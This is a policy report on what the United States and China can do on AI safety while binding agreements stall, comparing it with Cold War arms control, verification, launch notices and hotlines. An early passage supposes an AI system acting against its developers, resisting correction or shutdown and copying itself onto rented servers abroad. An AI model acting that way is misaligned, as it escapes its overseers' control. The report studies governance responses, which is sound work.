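# What can be built for AI safety while international agreements are stalled

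## What a stalled agreement leaves possible

Binding international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are not on offer in late 2026. The dangers that would justify them remain, so the question is what governments, companies and researchers can do in the meantime. Most of the options were tried during earlier deadlocks over nuclear, biological and space weapons, when rival states installed crisis hotlines, let their scientists meet, developed ways to monitor weapons they had not yet agreed to limit, and sometimes held back unilaterally. Some of these measures failed, but others worked, and a few led to treaties.

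The case for international rules is that a country cannot protect itself from some dangers of AI just by governing its own companies well. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Such a system might copy itself onto rented servers in any country with an internet connection. Another is misuse by non-state groups, such as criminals who use a model to break into computer networks or terrorists who use one to help make a biological weapon. The model's developer, its user and the victims may all be in different countries. Finally, AI could start or worsen a crisis between armed states. A military system might misread an event, or a government might mistake an accident in a rival's system for a deliberate attack, with little time to check.

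Officials in Washington and Beijing accept at least part of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has been the main American voice on AI talks with China, said before talks in September 2026 that the United States was willing to discuss shared risks from AI (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump in November that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese readout in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

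A common danger does not produce an agreement by itself. In *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, Nikolai Sokov (2025), an arms control specialist in Vienna, lists this as one of the lessons that negotiators failed to learn. He argues that they thought a shared interest was enough because they took political commitment for granted. For about fifteen years, the United States and Russia have shared an interest in nuclear limits but have hardly negotiated.

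### What a treaty adds to a promise

A government can try to reassure a rival with a promise, but it can drop the promise the next day, it may have meant something narrower than the rival understood, and the rival may have no way of checking. A binding treaty addresses each of these weaknesses. It is a formally negotiated agreement that creates legal obligations between states and usually sets out how they will check compliance. A state that breaks the treaty breaks the law, and one that wants to leave normally has to give notice. The text lists what each party must do, so both know in advance what they are exchanging. Each party can also demand verification instead of asking for it as a favour. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment and judging whether that evidence is good enough.

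None of this requires the parties to trust each other. Sokov argues that the absence of trust is the reason to want a legally binding and verifiable treaty. But legal form alone is not enough. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of missiles, created a Special Verification Commission to settle doubts about compliance. When the two sides later accused each other of violations, they mostly neglected the commission and relied on occasional meetings and public statements. Sokov thinks this is one reason the treaty collapsed, but concedes that nobody can say whether the commission would have saved it.

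A treaty must be ratified, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and in Russia a majority of the lower house, the Duma, whose vote the upper house can review. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), by the former arms control negotiator George Bunn and the historian David Holloway, describes legislators in both countries as distrusting their own presidents, knowing little of foreign affairs and attaching conditions to their consent, which then provoke conditions on the other side. An American president can sometimes avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement. This can also be legally binding, but only on matters within the president's own authority, which probably doesn't extend to limiting what private companies may build.

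### Three forms of arms control

Bunn and Holloway asked how much two rivals could achieve without accepting that drawback. They had first studied the question at Stanford in 1990 and 1991, set it aside when treaties began to succeed, and returned to it when ratification nearly stopped. They distinguish three forms of arms control by how the parties record their understanding, what obligation it creates, and how fully it specifies what each side does in return.

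The first three rows of the table follow Bunn and Holloway. The last is an invented AI example, a ceiling of 10^28 operations on training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it often serves as a rough sign of the model's capability.

| | Formal agreement (binding treaty) | Informal agreement (political commitment) | Reciprocal unilateral measures |
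|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A detailed written text common to both sides | The same | Private messages, one side's announcement, or press accounts of what it did |
| Obligation | Legal | Political | Perhaps an expectation or an understanding |
| Reciprocity | Specified in the text | Specified in the text | Specified, in kind or merely equivalent, depending on what the sides have told each other |
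| A ceiling on training compute | A ratified treaty bans larger training runs and gives each side rights of inspection | After a summit, both leaders declare that they will not permit larger runs | One government halts larger runs at home, shows that it has done so, and waits to see whether the other follows |

To turn the ceiling into a treaty, negotiators would have to settle how to count operations, whether two shorter runs on the same model count as one, which records an inspector may see, and what happens after a suspected breach. The drafting would take time, but it would also force the parties to discover what they disagree about.

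A political commitment is a negotiated or declared promise between states that is not legally binding. The two leaders could announce the same ceiling in a joint statement the day they agreed on it, without needing a vote in either legislature. Either government could also abandon it without breaking any law, though doing so would do some harm to its reputation. Bunn and Holloway's examples range from summit communiqués to the detailed Stockholm Accord of 1986, which limited military manoeuvres. They observe that such documents often read more like a joint report than a contract, so their table overstates how detailed political commitments are as a class when it rates them equal to treaties.

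A recent example contains much less. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It has four short points. In the nuclear one, the presidents reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war or should ever fight one, and promise to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration has no numbers, dates or checks, and doesn't mention AI. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A training ceiling written in this style would only affirm that careful development is important, without setting a limit.

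A unilateral measure is a step that one state or company takes without an agreement that others will do the same. If rivals respond to one another with matching steps, still without a written agreement, these become reciprocal unilateral measures. Bunn and Holloway insist that such measures consist of actions, not just words. Their example is a government that removes 200 warheads from its missiles until further notice and stores them in a way that lets the other side confirm the removal. With AI, the United States might order its companies to stay below the ceiling and open the records of its largest data centres to outsiders. China might then impose the same ceiling, take another step it considered equivalent, or do nothing.

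This last form is quick, but it leaves the most in doubt. Bunn and Holloway describe the obligation it creates as "Expectation?" and "Understanding?", with the question marks in the original. If China answered the American ceiling with tighter testing, Washington might think China had done nothing in return, while Beijing thought it had fully reciprocated. Governments can avoid some of this doubt by talking before either acts, as they did in most of the successful cases. A state also doesn't always need a response. One purpose that Bunn and Holloway list for such steps is to reduce a military effort without reducing one's own security, whatever the rival does. A government that thought very large training runs endangered its own population would have a similar reason to restrain them.

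The forms can also be used in sequence. Bunn and Holloway recommended informal steps to keep reductions going until the legislatures became friendlier, when a treaty could codify what the two sides were already doing. They were writing about governments that owned the weapons, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. A company can take a unilateral measure but cannot sign a treaty, so the strongest form is open to the fewest parties.

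### Cold periods

In this report, a cold period is a span of years in which the main rivals make no binding agreements on the danger in question, whether or not they are talking. Signing a treaty that never takes effect does not end a cold period. Most of the historical evidence comes from four such periods in nuclear arms control.

The first deadlock, over a ban on nuclear tests, ended in 1963. Negotiations had begun in the late 1950s and soon stalled, but the delegations kept meeting. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted something constructive to do together, and the test-ban talks were already under way. Within months they had agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Sokov calls the first substantive arms control treaty. Sokov takes this as a reason to keep negotiating even without progress. It is a good example, though it took the most dangerous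 crisis of the Cold War to make the earlier talks useful.

The second ran from 1979 to 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union had just concluded SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter then withdrew the treaty from consideration in the Senate. New talks opened on medium-range missiles in 1981 and on long-range forces in 1982, but they did not prevent the war scare of autumn 1983, when Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations to attack. The Soviet Union broke off the talks and returned to them in 1985, after the worst of the crisis had passed. Two years later, the two governments signed the INF Treaty.

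In the late 1990s, arms control stalled because legislatures would not approve the many agreements that Washington and Moscow had signed, even though relations between the two governments were far better than in 1983. START II, which would have cut long-range nuclear forces further, had been before the Duma since June 1995. Also waiting were a comprehensive test ban, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, two treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones and amendments to the treaty limiting missile defences. Bunn and Holloway doubted that both legislatures would approve any of them before the new century.

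The present period began with the collapse of the INF Treaty in 2019 and worsened in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired. The two countries had extended it in 2021 but never agreed on a replacement. Working groups met in the summer and early autumn of 2020 and again in the winter of 2021–22. Sokov judges that the first round came close to success. The United States refused to resume the second after Russia attacked Ukraine, and when it became willing in 2023, Russia refused. The Korea Times reports that China rejects three-way reductions on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

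Contact and agreement varied independently across these periods. Diplomats talked through most of the first period, stopped for part of the second, and in the third had finished their work and were waiting for politicians. Over the longer run, talks have become less common. By Sokov's count, the two nuclear powers were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025.

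Sokov distinguishes negotiation from dialogue. In a negotiation, delegations meet daily for weeks or months. They ask questions, find out why the other side wants what it wants, and sometimes discover that it rejected a proposal only because the proposer had misunderstood its concern. In the "Strategic Stability Dialogue" held after 2010, American and Russian officials usually met twice a year for a day or two, which gave them time for little more than reading out formal statements. The distinction is useful for AI, where the word "dialogue" has been used often over the past year.

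### The position in December 2026

The United States and China have never concluded a binding agreement limiting advanced AI, so they have no lapsed treaty to revive and no inspection system to inherit. Their situation resembles that of the United States and the Soviet Union before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty more than it resembles any later deadlock in nuclear arms control.

The United States and China have been in contact about AI on and off since 2024. Officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva in May of that year, which produced no commitments. In Lima a few months later, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden made a political commitment that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva dialogue did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

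Trump and Xi started again in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to the official fact sheet, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and its next exchange was due by November (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting serious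 AI incidents.

They remain far apart on global rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed diplomacy but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected a "globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that the United States has also asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI. Trump's own remarks have been less consistent. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, after meeting Xi, he said the two had agreed that guardrails were good. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle AI.

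Xi, by contrast, called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen for the United States and China to coordinate on AI's security risks, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) recounts. Calling for coordination does not specify what China would cap or what inspections it would allow, so it is not an offer of binding limits that only Washington is refusing. China has argued against nuclear reductions on the grounds that a smaller power should not have to bargain as an equal. It could make the same argument about AI if it thought itself behind and did not want a treaty to keep it there.

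The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026. Nine days earlier, Bessent had raised expectations by saying that it would advance the new dialogue, in which the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The results were modest. The readout in Xiong records that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, and that Trump favoured more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account. On his return, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should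 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its planned November round, since neither the Chinese readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Even if officials did meet, that would make two exchanges in three months, the first on the sidelines of trade talks. This looks more like the Strategic Stability Dialogue than the test-ban negotiations. Rivalry also continued during this period. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

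The deadlock concerns binding rules, and contact is more frequent than it was a year ago. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and praising each other while their disputes over chips and export controls remained unchanged. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

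## Which differences between weapons and AI matter for the comparison

With no earlier AI treaty to build on, people designing measures for AI have looked to other dangerous technologies, especially nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects ranging from the first attempts to control nuclear fission to deterrence, international inspections and safety rules for power stations. The usual argument for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power and could cause a catastrophe. The usual objections are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon, that it consists largely of software, that private companies build it, that it changes quickly, and that governments disagree about its dangers in a way they did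 not after Hiroshima.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object to different things. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, calls the comparison with nuclear war misleadingly simple and prefers nuclear winter, whose harms would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to arms control for AI itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, uses nuclear arms control as its main reference, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence and partly because several comparisons would have fragmented a short paper. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing an illustration, but they do not show that nuclear measures would work on AI.

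Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, since it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That justifies the research, but a government considering a particular measure also needs to know which feature of the weapons case made the measure work, and whether AI shares that feature. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium is unusually easy to track because it is rare and emits radiation. A measure that depends on this would be much less effective for computer chips, but the difference doesn't affect a hotline between two capitals.

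### Showing enough without showing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, when they should prefer an agreement that leaves them equally secure for less money than an arms race. A state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect, so fear of cheating does not fully explain the rarity. An agreement is still hard to reach because inspection may also reveal other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few shells are in store.

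They set this out in a model in which one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitoring detects the attempt, and k its cost. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with facing punishment, and S is what the agreement saves both sides. Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, the state will comply if

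[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the agreement ends if the new weapons appear or if the monitor catches the attempt. The right side is the expected gain. With the invented values S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.5, if secret arming has a 20% chance of success per period, monitoring must detect it about 22% of the time. If the chance of success doubles and nothing else changes, the required detection rate rises to about 79%.

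This gives a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum. But if spies and satellites already reveal enough, the monitored state doesn't need to grant any access.

In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the minimum access that inspectors needed was more than Saddam Hussein could safely give. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding them. But the same office protected Saddam, who lived in the palaces, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, which American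 officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 war.

The INF Treaty shows that better-designed inspections can help detect violations while exposing fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them itself. American negotiators later limited the request to one missile production site and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides accepted the remaining risk.

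Two questions follow for any weapons measure someone wants to copy for AI. Can a rival see what it needs to without the other side's help? If it can't, what else would it learn from the access it needs?

### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The difficulty of inspection depends heavily on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the variation with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, given the technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors will see more secrets.

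They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Agreement was easiest where military uses were distinct and the technology had few other roles. Where neither was true, almost every attempt to set limits failed, and they called this the "dead zone". The first four rows below follow their classification.

| | Are military uses easy to tell apart? | Integration | Result |
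|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from about 1970 | Yes | Low | Limits without inspections at first |
| Nuclear fuel plants | No | Low | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | High | Limits that spies and press reports could check |
| Fermenters and other modern biotechnology | No | High | A ban without adequate verification |
| AI data centres | The building is visible, its work is not | High | No limits so far |

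Technologies can move between these categories. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space rockets and military missiles. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both before agreeing to a freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreements of that decade to this change, but a paper Vaynman wrote with Coe credits better satellites instead. If satellites were decisive, agreements on AI may have to wait for better sensors. If the visible differences between missiles and space rockets mattered more, AI developers could help now by making their activity easier to recognise, for instance by confining the largest training runs to dedicated data centres.

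A fermenter is a much harder case, because it can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI data centres between the silo and the fermenter. Data centres need buildings, power and cooling that outsiders can observe, but one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the cluster's chip inventory and network traffic could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

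Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They expect insurmountable challenges in controlling AI, because any sign of military use would be hidden in the code, and showing a rival the code could expose many other systems. This warning is serious, but it is an extrapolation, because their data exclude technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

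Their forecast also concerns the distinction between military and civilian use, which many AI measures do not make. A ceiling on training compute would apply to all large runs, so a monitor would need to establish a run's size but not its purpose. But useful civilian projects above the ceiling would also have to stop. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could similarly have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, at an enormous cost to their economies. The question of what a rival can see should therefore be about the distinction a measure actually makes, such as the one between large and small training runs.

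Many measures also set no limits. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, although states can then respond only after harm has occurred. Technology is also not the only factor in whether arms control is possible. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make it possible between adversaries.

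### Companies, copies, speed and a decisive lead

Governments keep nuclear weapons under strict control but have much less power over the companies that lead AI development (McNamara 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*). After two governments reach an understanding, each must therefore get its own companies to comply. Earlier international agreements have also had to deal with private companies. International inspectors check many private nuclear power companies, and chemical firms won protection for their trade secrets when governments negotiated the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. An American laboratory might therefore worry as much about disclosure to an American competitor as about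 disclosure to China. Any proposal should consider who has to carry out the measure and whether the party promising it can ensure that they do.

A trained model is also far easier to reproduce than a bomb. Its abilities are stored in its weights, a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy. A state that has built one nuclear weapon needs more uranium or plutonium for the next, so controls on those materials remain useful. A second copy of a model needs only storage, and chips to run it on. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. According to Daley, detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. It therefore matters whether a measure takes effect before the weights are copied, since nobody can undo that step.

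The speed of development affects how long a measure stays useful. Battleships took years to build, so rivals had time to notice a violation and respond. A limit on training compute could become outdated much sooner, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Some models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Someone must therefore be able to revise the limit quickly. Baker found that at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, changes that members could adopt by majority vote spread much faster than changes that national legislatures had to ratify.

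The last difference is in what each side thinks it could win. Rivals who expect to remain roughly level have reason to warn each other about new developments. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would help its rival at its own expense by giving such a warning. A similar problem arose with nuclear weapons. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on the later Non-Proliferation Treaty only because each had become vulnerable to the other.

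Coe and Vaynman's model seems to imply that a decisive lead need not prevent agreement. They show that if monitoring exposed no secrets, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, because both sides would save the cost of arming. But the state that holds back must receive concessions worth at least as much as it could expect to gain by going ahead, and a government that expects lasting dominance would ask for a lot. The model also treats arming only as an expense, while AI development can earn money. Restraint in AI therefore saves less than restraint in missile building, and may even cost more than it saves. So the final question about a proposed measure is whether the side that believes it is ahead would still want it.

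### Where the cases are alike

Some similarities between weapons and AI make it easier to borrow from arms control. AI companies train their largest models on thousands of specialised chips, and Baker finds that the supply chain for these chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium and nuclear equipment. Most of the few leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments could begin without waiting for the rest of the world. They would eventually need the cooperation of other countries that host relevant chips and cloud services.

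It helps that both governments would also like to avoid accidents, but even cooperation on safety can expose secrets. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A government could probably give a rival general lessons about testing AI models more easily than it could share the tests themselves.

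These similarities make Baker cautiously optimistic. The strongest verification systems for three types of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, though weaker early versions did. Baker argues that, after substantial preparation, checking compliance with rules on very large training runs would pose mostly problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. This argument covers only verification and does not show that governments will want the rules.

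Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, see a closer parallel with biological weapons. Developers can build autonomous weapons on civilian hardware and adapt a logistics model for targeting, and major powers resist binding rules. This does not necessarily contradict Baker, who writes about large clusters of chips, while they write about weapons such as drones, which may need much less computing power and may be harder to monitor than a data centre.

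The same study found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements had no oversight arrangements, which it treats as a sign of fragility. This is sometimes true, but an agreement without inspectors is weak only if the parties have no other way to find out what they need to know. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because governments could see battleships under construction.

### Advance notice of a launch and of a training run

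A missile test can look like the start of an attack. To reduce that danger, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow on 31 May 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles from land and submarines at least 24 hours ahead. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area, according to an American statement from that day held by the Reagan Library (1988). A notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

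The arrangement has outlasted most related treaties. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that it still operates between Washington and Moscow, and that Russia and China have a similar agreement, as do India and Pakistan. Extending it to all states is harder. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on every state to give a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, according to Sputnik's *美國及另外40國呼籲對發射彈道導彈進行提前通報* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as untenable, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

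Suppose that Washington and Beijing wanted to do the same for AI by announcing every training run above a certain size. The six questions give these answers:

| | Missile launch | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rival see what it needs to see without help? | Yes, radar can track the missile in flight | Only in part: it may see the data centre, but not what the chips are doing |
| What else would it learn? | Very little | Something about the company's schedule and its supply of chips |
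| Can the party making the promise ensure compliance? | Yes, its own forces launch the missile | Only if it can make companies report |
| Does the measure take effect before the step nobody can undo? | Yes | Yes, if notice comes before training begins |
| How soon will it need revision? | Seldom | Often, as smaller runs become more capable |
| Would the side that is ahead still want it? | Probably, since both sides fear a false alarm | Only if it doubts that its lead will last |

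The biggest problem is in the first row. A rival will detect an unannounced missile launch within minutes, but it may never find out about an unannounced training run, or may find out only when the finished model appears. The two notices also serve different purposes. A launch notice keeps the rival from mistaking a test, which it will see anyway, for an attack. A training run gives the rival nothing to misinterpret at the time, and notice of it would instead warn of a capability that might arrive some months later. That information is more valuable to a rival, so governments would be more reluctant to share it.

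A direct copy of the 1988 agreement would therefore be weak, but a modest version might still be worth trying. Each government could announce the developer, the month training is due to start and a broad size range, leaving out the model's design and data. Technical staff could review the threshold every few months. The notices would not prove that no other runs were under way, but each government would learn whether its rival could get companies to report at all. Governments could add more detail later. The START I treaty of 1991 added information on the radio signals from missile tests to the three items required in 1988, according to the US State Department page *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement*.

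Daley considers a far more demanding arrangement, which would ban undeclared runs above a threshold and support the ban with chip records and inspections. This would address the objection about hidden runs, but it would require giving monitors the kind of access that exposes other secrets.

The original purpose of launch notices carries over better to AI activities that a rival can already observe, such as a large exercise with autonomous drones near a disputed border. The rival's armed forces would see the drones anyway, and a day's notice could help them recognise that it was an exercise, without anyone disclosing the software.

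## Confidence-building measures and incident channels

The launch notices of 1988 were a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a rival's conduct easier to predict or understand without limiting what it may own or build. Suppose an army is about to move 30,000 soldiers towards a border. An arms limit might forbid the army from having that many soldiers, and verification would gather evidence on whether it complied. Under a confidence-building measure, the army's government would tell the neighbour some weeks ahead that the soldiers are coming for an exercise, and when they will leave. The army is as strong as before, but the neighbour is less likely to mistake the exercise for an invasion.

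These categories overlap a little, since a promise to announce exercises is itself a commitment that inspectors can verify. Some of the Cold War measures described below were binding agreements and others were political commitments, but even the binding ones mainly obliged the parties to talk, give warning or keep their distance.

### Why a rival might believe an announcement

An attacker can also announce an exercise, so it isn't obvious why a notice should reassure anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that in a tense season there is a 2% chance that the other side is gathering troops for an attack and a 20% chance that it is doing so for an exercise. A government that sees the troops and knows nothing else should put the chance of an attack at 2 in 22, or about 9%.

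Now suppose the other side announces nine exercises in ten, while an attacker would falsely announce an exercise only one time in ten. If troops appear after an announcement, the chance of an attack is about 1%. If they appear without one, it is about 47%. A government can therefore use the announcements both as reassurance and, when they are missing, as a warning. But if attackers always gave false notice, the chance of an attack after an announcement would be 10%, and the announcements would no longer be reassuring.

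Advance notice is most reassuring when an attacker would not want to give it. Announcing an exercise six weeks ahead would give up surprise, and admitting foreign observers would risk exposing the plan. An attacker could easily give a false assurance by telephone, so a call is weaker evidence. It may still help a government that already suspects an accident and wants a reason to wait.

### The Cold War measures

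| Measure | Main content | Threshold or deadline | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct telegraph link between Washington and Moscow | None; the leaders decide when to use it | Recovering from the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea | Three to five days' warning, as a rule, of dangerous activities | Good |
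| Helsinki Final Act, August 1975 | Notice of large military exercises in Europe | More than 25,000 troops; 21 days | Good |
| Stockholm Document, September 1986 | Notice of smaller exercises, with observers and inspections | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 42 days | Very bad when talks began, better at the end |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, September 1987 | Permanently staffed offices that exchange notices | Set by the agreements they serve | Improving |

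The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. The line opened in August 1963 and carried text rather than speech, because text is easier to translate exactly and gives leaders time to think before they answer. It proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could track the aircraft but could not know their orders. Leaders could also use the line to deceive. When President Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev falsely replied that the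 Afghan government had asked for the troops.

American and Soviet crews harassed one another at sea for years before their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement forbids crews to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, for instance by aiming guns or missile launchers at them, and tells crews how to signal their intentions. It doesn't restrict the number of ships or where they may sail. Negotiators left out a minimum distance between ships because they could not agree on one. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review recent incidents. Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) found that dangerous encounters had become less common, and partly credited the navies' habit of settling complaints privately. The agreement could not settle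 disputes about where ships had a right to be. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The Helsinki rules were weaker. Thirty-five states accepted them, but inviting observers was optional, and the rules covered only a strip of Soviet territory 250 kilometres deep. In September 1981, while Moscow was pressing Poland to suppress the Solidarity movement, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise called Zapad-81 without giving the number of troops, which the rules called for. The rules also did not cover the exercise that frightened Moscow most, NATO's Able Archer in 1983. They applied only to exercises above a set number of soldiers, and Able Archer was a rehearsal by NATO staff for releasing nuclear weapons, with few soldiers in the field.

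The Stockholm agreement fixed several of these faults. Besides lowering the threshold and doubling the notice period, it required states to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more and to publish a calendar of exercises each year. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the other state had no right to refuse, and its inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its soil for decades, but in August 1986 the chief of its general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm to accept them. A year later, American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk.

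Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed the risk reduction centres in the early 1980s. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the present American and Russian centres as a secure, round-the-clock link for messages that arms control agreements require. Most of the traffic is routine. The centres carry launch notices, and since 2013 Washington and Moscow have also been able to use them for cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used its centre to warn Russia against interfering in the American election.

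Only the Stockholm talks began when relations were at their worst. They opened in January 1984, less than two months after the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles, and succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The hotline was set up only after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1968 the United States proposed the talks that led to the naval agreement, but the Soviet Union took more than two years to accept. Bad relations were much less of a problem for measures already in place, and both the naval agreement and the hotline lasted through the early 1980s. This is a good reason for the United States and China to set up an AI channel while their presidents are still on friendly terms.

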